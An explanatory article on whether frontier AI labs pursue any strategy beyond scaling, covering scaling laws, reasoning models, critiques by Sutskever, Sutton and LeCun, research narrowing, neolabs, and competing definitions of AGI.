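# Whether Frontier AI Development Has a Strategic Direction Beyond Scaling

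## What scaling is, and what would count as a direction beyond it

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a model by giving it more computing power, more data and more adjustable parameters while keeping the method largely the same. Since about 2020, a handful of companies have relied mainly on scaling to build general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics argue that these companies are only doing more of the same, with no research programme of their own, no clear goal and no plan for what happens if they succeed. The companies reply that they chose scaling deliberately and that it now serves specific goals, mainly building AI that can do AI research.

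Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The leading three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a survey of the industry in the second quarter of 2026 by the newsletter Second Thoughts, put the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much, the other two being Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

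### How a lab builds a model

Compute is the industry's word for processing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the power, hardware and capacity that developers need to build and run AI systems. A lab needs compute to train models, run experiments and answer its users, and all three draw on the same stock of chips.

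Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, change a little with every error. The average error is called the loss, and lower is better. Labs often report the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

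Small changes in this number go with very large changes in what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal figures, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of live candidates fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1 over that span.

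The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score for the result. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants during RL. He adds that pretraining loss does not measure any of this. Pachocki says pretraining gives a model latent abilities, which RL and other techniques then draw out, though he acknowledges that newer methods blur this distinction.

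A reasoning model is trained with RL to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It can use extra compute both in training and each time it generates a chain of thought.

The last basic term is recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Anthropic now defines the term more narrowly in *When AI builds itself*, as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable.

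Many people use the phrase more loosely, for any loop in which AI speeds up the humans who build AI. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, objects to this loose usage and distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to its own further production, from a strong kind. The employee is seriously alarmed only by AI that controls the development of its successors with little human oversight. A lab that announces "AI that does AI research" as its aim could mean either kind, and they call for very different plans.

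### How scaling became the main method

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it overtake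 those that depend on their designers' insight, usually a little after the designers' project has ended.

"The Bitter Lesson" argues from four fields that Sutton chose. It recommends search and learning methods but does not call for ever larger language models, and Sutton has since criticized the companies that built them. The essay also leaves open how much a given amount of compute will improve results.

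Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a number on that. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grew, so long as neither of the other two held it back. Design choices such as the depth or width of the network mattered little within a wide range. For compute, the fitted formula was

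$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $C_c$ is a constant, about $3.1 \times 10^8$ petaflop-days, that depends on the way the text is cut into tokens. (A petaflop-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second.) The formula assumes that the lab divides its compute in the best way between a bigger model and longer training.

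Suppose a lab raises its compute tenfold, from 1,000 petaflop-days to 10,000. Dividing the new loss by the old one makes the constant cancel:

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$$

A tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by about 11 percent, in this case from 1.88 to 1.68. Perplexity, the effective number of candidates for the next token, falls from 6.6 to 5.4. A second tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss would require about a million times as much compute, if the law held that far.

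It can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Theorists therefore usually write the law with a floor, as in the deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_{\infty}$ is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ applies only to the loss above the floor. The text treats the law as a local empirical fit with a slope that can vary between settings. Still, the 2020 figure has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds that nearly all of them get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit the curve without a floor.

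Scaling attracted labs because they could predict the gain in advance, even though ten times the compute reduced loss by only 11 percent. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal body of code by fitting a curve of this kind to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Few researchers can tell their funders so precisely what more money will achieve. But the curve predicts only loss, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

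The 2020 paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget, and the advice turned out to be wrong. It recommended putting most of any new compute into bigger models, with only a little more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this with more than 400 training runs, and modelled the loss as a sum of three terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

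$E$ is the minimum loss, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters ($N$), and the third is the loss added by having too few training tokens ($D$). The best use of a given amount of compute balances the last two terms, and the fits showed that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the older recipe used 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, while the corrected one multiplies both by a little over three.

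Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and every other large model in the comparison across a wide range of tasks, and its smaller size meant it needed less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made models stopped early look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Most of the 2020 models were also very small.

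The episode suggests that scaling involves more than spending. Two labs with identical compute could train very different models, and finding the better recipe took research. A critic can fairly answer that the research only made it more efficient to produce the same kind of model.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has dated the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The method had already begun to change by September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. GPT-4o had solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among a thousand attempts at each.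 The model's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time, and OpenAI noted that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from the limits on pretraining.

Pretraining loss does not capture this kind of gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Pretraining has also sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

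Labs soon began to scale the new method too. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, the research group Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in compute for reasoning training to slow eventually to the growth rate of training compute overall, about fourfold a year. So whether the turn to reasoning counts as a departure from scaling depends on whether one looks at the change of method in 2024 or the scaling that followed.

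### Three questions in one complaint

The charge that the labs have "no direction" can mean at least three things. It can mean they lack a research direction, with their own ideas about what to try next and why it should work. It can mean they have no goal definite enough for anyone to tell whether they have reached it. Or it can mean they have no plan for what they would do with a system more capable than its makers and how they would keep control of it.

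A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another. Chinchilla came out of a clear line of research whose immediate aim was a lower loss for the same money. A promise to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, sounds like a goal but contains no research idea, and people disagree on what would fulfil it. Sarma and colleagues trace part of the disagreement over AGI forecasts to differing definitions.

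Pachocki's article is a good case because it answers some of the questions much more clearly than others. The research direction is plainly to train better predictors of text and code, increasingly with AI's help. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". In response, he proposes that labs agree on common limits and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor their models. A reader could reasonably think the research direction is excellent and the proposal far too thin, or the reverse.

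### A yardstick for strategy

Judging whether a lab has a strategy requires a standard that doesn't simply reward the critic's favourite research programme. Richard Rumelt, a scholar of business strategy, offers one in *The perils of bad strategy*, published in McKinsey Quarterly. He argues that a good strategy has a kernel of three parts: a diagnosis that identifies the critical difficulty, a guiding policy that sets an overall approach to it, and coherent actions that support one another in carrying out the policy.

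Rumelt's example is Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips, when it was a struggling young maker of graphics chips. Its diagnosis in 1995 was that it was losing the performance race. Its policy was to release a better chip every six months, when the industry took eighteen. Its actions were to run three development teams on overlapping schedules, invest heavily in simulation to avoid delays, and take control of its own driver software. Rumelt contrasts this with a chief executive whose "20/20 plan" was to grow revenue by 20 percent a year at a 20 percent profit margin. When asked what would have to happen for the company to get there, the chief executive talked about the will to win.

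Rumelt wrote about firms competing for customers, and frontier labs claim larger purposes, so his account needs some adapting. Five tests of coherence follow from it. A lab could pass all five and still cause a disaster, which is one reason to consider consequences separately.

1. An aim that the lab could miss. Rumelt complains of objectives that merely restate a desirable state of affairs. "Benefit humanity" is of this kind, since no date or result would show that a lab had failed at it. Lower pretraining loss is an aim that a lab can miss, though Pachocki concedes that it corresponds to no task people care about.

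2. A reasoned route to the aim. The lab should be able to name the main obstacle and explain why its approach gets past it. In 1979 International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, produced a thick strategic plan that never mentioned its inefficient factories or its dreadful labour relations, and after a long strike the company fell apart. Scaling laws provide a reasoned route to lower loss. Getting from lower loss to an automated scientist takes a further argument.

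3. Resources that follow the route. For a frontier lab this means compute above all, then staff and money. If a lab calls something its first priority and gives it a sliver of the chips, the allocation is better evidence than the announcement.

4. Something that the lab gives up. Strategy "is at least as much about what an organization does not do" as about what it does, in a line from Rumelt's book that appears in The Week's *Strategize smarter*. The computer maker DEC shows the alternative. In 1992 its executives could not choose between computers, chips and customer services, and settled on a statement about "high-quality products and services" that ruled nothing out. A lab passes if it has closed a product, left a market to others or delayed a release for the sake of its aim.

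5. Persistence when rivals move. This one is not on Rumelt's list, but it follows from treating strategy as a choice. Nvidia's policy outlasted Intel's entry into its market in 1998 and Intel's exit a year later. If a lab changes course whenever a competitor launches something, the competitor is choosing the course. Holding on can also be plain stubbornness, and by Rumelt's reckoning DEC turned to chips five years too late. A change of course therefore counts against a lab only when the lab can give no reason for it beyond what the rival did.

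## The case that scaling crowded out research

Ilya Sutskever, who did much to start the age of scaling, now says it is over. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what large neural networks could do, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the field was back to inventing things, "just with big computers".

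He explains the rise of scaling mostly in terms of investment. A company that scaled up pretraining could roughly predict what it would get for its money, while one that paid researchers to look for new ideas could not. Firms chose the low-risk option, so they all ended up doing the same thing. He says there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

Likewise, he thinks the labs have all now fixed on AI that improves itself because they are short of alternatives. The labs present that goal as their direction, and OpenAI gives quite different reasons for choosing it.

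Sutskever also disputes that research needs the largest budgets. The AlexNet team used two GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI runs on. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He grants that compute determines who builds the best system when everyone shares an approach, but thinks it takes far less to show that a new approach works. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only as people tested it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with fifty ideas and little compute may struggle to tell which of them would keep working at larger scales.

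### Good scores and poor learning

Sutskever's main evidence in 2025 was that models did very well on hard tests, yet their economic effect lagged far behind. As an example, he described a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

Sutskever blames part of this on how labs choose training tasks. In pretraining nobody has to choose, because the model gets all the text there is. In RL a team has to decide which tasks to set, and he suspects that teams, without quite meaning to, draw on the public tests they want to look good on at launch. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

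He thinks the underlying problem is poor generalization, meaning that what a model learns in one setting carries over badly to others. People need far less practice; a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Transformer makes a similar comparison with Waymo's driverless system, which has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones but still sometimes drives in circles.

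Sutskever accepts that evolution did the teenager's pretraining for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and our ancestors needed neither, so he infers that humans have a better way of learning. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people designed mathematics and programming languages for human minds, so it is not very surprising that people learn them well. He also acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than scientists think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

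The one remedy Sutskever described is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function would give it an earlier signal, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But it cannot be the missing principle, because by his account it would only make RL more efficient, and labs can do anything it does without it, more slowly.

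The claim of a mismatch now looks weaker than the point about learning. In 2026, Transformer described current models as "shockingly capable" of many long, complicated tasks without supervision, though still often unreliable on work with many steps. The gap in learning efficiency remains, but it matters to a lab only where practice problems are scarce. In programming and mathematics, a lab can generate millions of them and check the answers by machine.

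### Sutton: a goal and a life after training

In the abstract for his 2025 talk *The OaK Architecture*, published by the Alberta research institute Amii, Richard Sutton wrote of AI that "to a large extent it has lost its way". His criticism is awkward for the labs because many people cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as the reason to scale language models.

Sutton's argument starts from a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal gives a learner a standard for its actions, and in RL the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model in pretraining learns what a person would say next. After release, it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and it does not learn from unexpected outcomes. Sutton told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that such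 a model has no ground truth. He also rejected the idea that pretraining supplies a useful first draft of knowledge, because a draft has to approximate some truth.

Patel replied that predicting the next token is itself a goal, and Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Patel then cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said plainly had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that they did, but distinguished mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of a move, from the physical world, where it has to act to find them out.

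The concession narrows the dispute a good deal. "Language models have no goal" describes pretraining, and labs now follow pretraining with large amounts of RL. They still differ from Sutton on where the score comes from and when the learning stops. Engineers choose the tasks and the scoring, then freeze the model's weights (its parameters) before customers use it. Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from whatever happens to it. Freezing the weights is no longer quite universal. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, points out in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that the programming tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour. But it does so in large batches pooled from many people, so no single user can teach it anything in particular.

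The remaining option is the compromise Patel favours, starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton sees nothing wrong with this in principle, but he raises the historical objection from "The Bitter Lesson" and adds that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. AlphaZero, for instance, improved on AlphaGo by teaching itself without human knowledge. This argument relies on precedent, and Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most jobs lack.

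OaK is Sutton's sketch of the alternative. An OaK agent would learn a model of how the world responds to its actions and use it to plan. All its parts would keep learning for as long as it ran. Each weight would have its own learning speed, also learned, so that a new experience could change a few weights a lot and leave the rest almost untouched. Sutton expects this to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it knew.

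The agent would also make its own abstractions in a cycle of five steps. A household robot, for example, picks out a feature of its experience, such as an open door, and sets itself the task of opening the door. It learns a way of behaving that does this, which Sutton calls an option, and learns what usually follows when it uses that option. It then plans with "open the door" as a single step, without working through every movement of its arm.

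Only parts of the agent exist so far. Sutton's group has published one in *Nature*, an algorithm called continual backprop that keeps adding randomly set units to a network as it trains so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build the whole agent, and they hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers couldn't simply apply the new algorithms to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch. Performance would get worse before it got better, so he thinks the big labs, which are tied to their products, can't follow. But performance would also get worse at first if the approach were wrong, so outsiders may not learn much from Oak Lab's early results.

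Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but he estimates that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" and objects to treating it as the whole.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that current models predict the wrong things. Language models predict the next token, and image generators predict pixels. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract description that leaves out detail, and predicts that description instead. He hopes this will produce a world model, an internal picture of what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. According to Transformer, a robot running one version of JEPA moved objects it had never encountered before on command, though such planning works only for short, specific tasks so far. LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs, to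 extend the approach. World models now have mainstream support too. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large ones, though of the generative kind that LeCun rejects.

### The survey of AI researchers

LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reported the remark alongside a survey suggesting that most academics in the field agreed.

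The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field and published the results in March 2025 (AAAI 2025). Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", The Decoder reported. According to the report, current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and lacked the kind of structured memory of past events that people have. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, called the vast investments in scaling misplaced, in remarks quoted by TechSpot.

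The 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people, though TechSpot reported it as a share of them all, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent took the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent took those on robots and other embodied systems. Academics made up 67 percent of respondents and corporate researchers 19 percent, and about a fifth were students.

The wording matters more, because someone at a frontier lab could agree that scaling early 2025 methods would fall short and still believe that the lab was finding better methods. The result is evidence against a plan to do nothing except scale, but it doesn't show that the companies have no other ideas.

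Some of the respondents' expectations already look dated. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62 percent thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. One of OpenAI's models has since begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, though whether these came from larger scale or better methods is a separate question. The respondents' expectations about continual learning have held up better, since developers still normally freeze a model's weights at release.

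### How a field narrows

Historians and economists of technology can explain convergence without assuming that anyone was timid. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea in AI succeeds partly because suitable hardware and software happen to exist. Researchers had worked out many of the key concepts of deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s, but these succeeded only in the 2010s, when data had become plentiful and chip companies had built fast graphics processors for video games. Deep learning's success then drew money into more data and computing infrastructure suited to it, and rival ideas fell further behind. On this view, the labs bet on scale partly because hardware developed for video games happened to suit deep learning.

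Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, place Hooker's argument within a larger pattern. A technology that gets ahead early attracts complementary investment and may be hard to abandon even after its defects become plain. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. Early military demand likewise locked the nuclear industry into light-water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use. Diversity also suffers because it is a public good. A researcher who keeps an unfashionable method alive bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits from it if the fashionable one fails. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which sensible individuals therefore crowd into the leading technology, even though society would gain if some stayed out.

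They then looked for the effect in AI papers from a large public repository of preprints. They sorted the papers by theme with a topic model, a statistical method that infers subjects from words that occur together. They then measured how varied the research was and compared papers with private-sector authors to the rest. Variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research that involved companies was less varied than academic research and had more influence, judged by citations and collaborations. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, ethics, and uses such as health.

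The paper was last revised in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and it found stagnation rather than collapse. Research on language models has since grown sharply. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Language models overtook reinforcement learning as the top topic in 2024. The shift was larger still in natural language processing. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that language models account for more than 60 percent of papers there, compared with around 20 percent at the main machine-learning conferences by 2024.

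The evidence that language models crowded out other research is mixed. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. Excluding language-model papers, the total still grew from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Most other work grew but lost share. Some subjects stalled. The number of papers on neural machine translation, once a defining topic at the main language-processing conference, has been flat since 2022. But Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose almost as abruptly as those on language models, from practically none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025.

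Keyword counts miss papers that use language models under another name, so the true share is probably higher. Stock phrases can also distort measures of variety. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), removing 105 phrases that publishers require eliminates much of the apparent sharp narrowing in the health and life sciences after 2022. The study describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI, while variety in physics and mathematics hardly changed.

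All of these studies count published papers. Sutskever's complaint is about companies, which keep much of their research private, and about compute and talent more than publications. The evidence for it is the similarity of the labs' products and the testimony of people who have worked at them.

### The neolabs

Some of the dissenters have raised money to test their ideas. Journalists call the new research-first companies neolabs, and many of their founders came from frontier labs. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that *The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

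That is little output for the money, though a company founded to do slow research should have few products in its second year. Not all the neolabs are betting against language models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and released Tinker, a service for customizing AI models that is useful to researchers and developers who accept the current approach.

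SSI is a purer case. Its website announces "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described this as a mind that can learn any job, like a very able and eager fifteen-year-old, rather than one that already knows them all. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Sutskever argued that this bought nearly as much research as the larger labs could do, because they spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in SSI, according to Singh.

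SSI originally planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, to stay out of what Sutskever calls the rat race. Asked in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, he said "Maybe", because superintelligence might take too long and he had come to think the public needs to see powerful AI in use to understand it. He had no plan for revenue and expected the answer to become clear later.

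By the tests that Rumelt's account of coherent strategy suggests, SSI does well at giving up alternatives. It has forgone customers, and Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. It does badly at explaining how it will reach its goal. When Patel asked how researchers should rethink training so that machines learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He takes the existence of human beings as evidence that the missing principle exists. He forecast a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, within 5 to 20 years, but did not show how he arrived at that range.

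The complaint against the labs is that they cannot say what they would do other than scale, but their best-known critic has not publicly said either. SSI may have excellent ideas, and secrecy is normal in a competitive business. Sutton, however, has described an alternative. Anyone can read the outline of OaK and argue with it, and the public could see if Oak Lab failed.

Sutskever later softened the forecast too. He had told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but in a clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), he said that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing. Better models cannot refute that claim unless he says what they will remain unable to do. His remarks on generalization come closest to providing a test, which is whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job from about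 as much experience as a person needs, without a team of engineers first building practice tasks for it.

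## The case that the goal is undefined

Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun all hope to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but they think the labs have picked a poor way of doing it. Other critics object to the goal itself. They say researchers do not agree on what artificial general intelligence is, and so cannot use it to decide which experiment to run next or whether the last one helped.

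Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of the argument in their position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The sixteen researchers, who work at universities, non-profits and companies, describe six "traps" that stop a field from choosing good goals. None is unique to AGI, but they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

### The six traps

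People who use the same word easily assume they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus, and their examples are news stories, company marketing and research papers that mention AGI as if everyone agreed on its meaning. They accept that a term can be contested. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but many now treat that disagreement as a real conflict of values and argue about it openly.

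A vague goal also weakens experiments, a trap the paper calls "supercharging bad science." In one case, researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects in a picture to the wider scene, without asking whether people do the same thing when they imagine. Vagueness also makes it easier for a team to present an exploratory finding as something it had set out to test.

Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. An example is "universal intelligence", a score that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, devised with Marcus Hutter. It averages how well an agent does across every task a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler tasks. The mathematics is precise, but calling this average "intelligence" was still a choice about what matters.

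A goal lottery occurs when a goal is adopted because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. The term echoes Hooker's "hardware lottery". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value an example, because it turns scientific and social questions into a commercial one.

Technical debt is the extra work that a programming shortcut creates later. Generality debt is similar, because a lab that promises a general system can put off deciding what the system is for. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system handles and whether its performance surprises people. Engineers also normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a system meant for every environment doesn't have.

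Normalized exclusion is the habit of setting goals without the people they affect. When a company announces that its model can replace some kind of specialist, journalists often repeat the claim without asking any specialists. Most university researchers are also excluded because they can't afford the compute that companies use to pursue AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many routes, spread its computing power among them, and give other disciplines, users and the people AI affects a larger role in choosing them.

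Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as a goal even if it could be better defined. They concede that careful attempts at a definition exist and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unify the field, and that unifying the field conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has too much hype attached to it for any definition to fix. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

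That proposal is the weakest part of the paper. Like "benefit humanity", it is an aim that no lab could fail to meet, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about what intelligence is. The call for many goals is also advice for the field, since a single company has to choose. A lab that committed to one aim while others chose differently would add to the variety. But the demand for specific goals does apply to a company, and the labs' own definitions have trouble meeting it.

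### Definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think this definition could be very useful to anyone interested in AI's effects. But in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they point out that it describes the state of the world more than any property of a machine. An AI can't outperform medical researchers unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect nobody to allow. So a lab can't check whether a new system meets the definition before releasing it.

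The charter's wording also had to work as a contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for years a clause in their agreements said Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so capability alone would not have met the definition.

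In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration it made that it had reached AGI, and that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end once the panel agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published no criteria for the panel and had not said who would sit on it. In April 2026, after the companies rewrote the deal again, OpenAI announced that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The companies may have had other commercial reasons for the change. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, they tried a profit figure and then a panel as tests for AGI, and ended up with payment terms that didn't depend on it.

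Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems and sets no single threshold for AGI. As described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one is better than everyone. Each grade applies to narrow or general systems, so the Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, while language models of around 2024 counted as Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that this still treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of breadth.

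### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that future observers might see Astra as marking AGI's arrival, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Earlier that year, he had described himself as "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*).

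Outside OpenAI, people measure AGI in different ways. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns skills it wasn't prepared for. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can write a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser reports this view in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, along with that of Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

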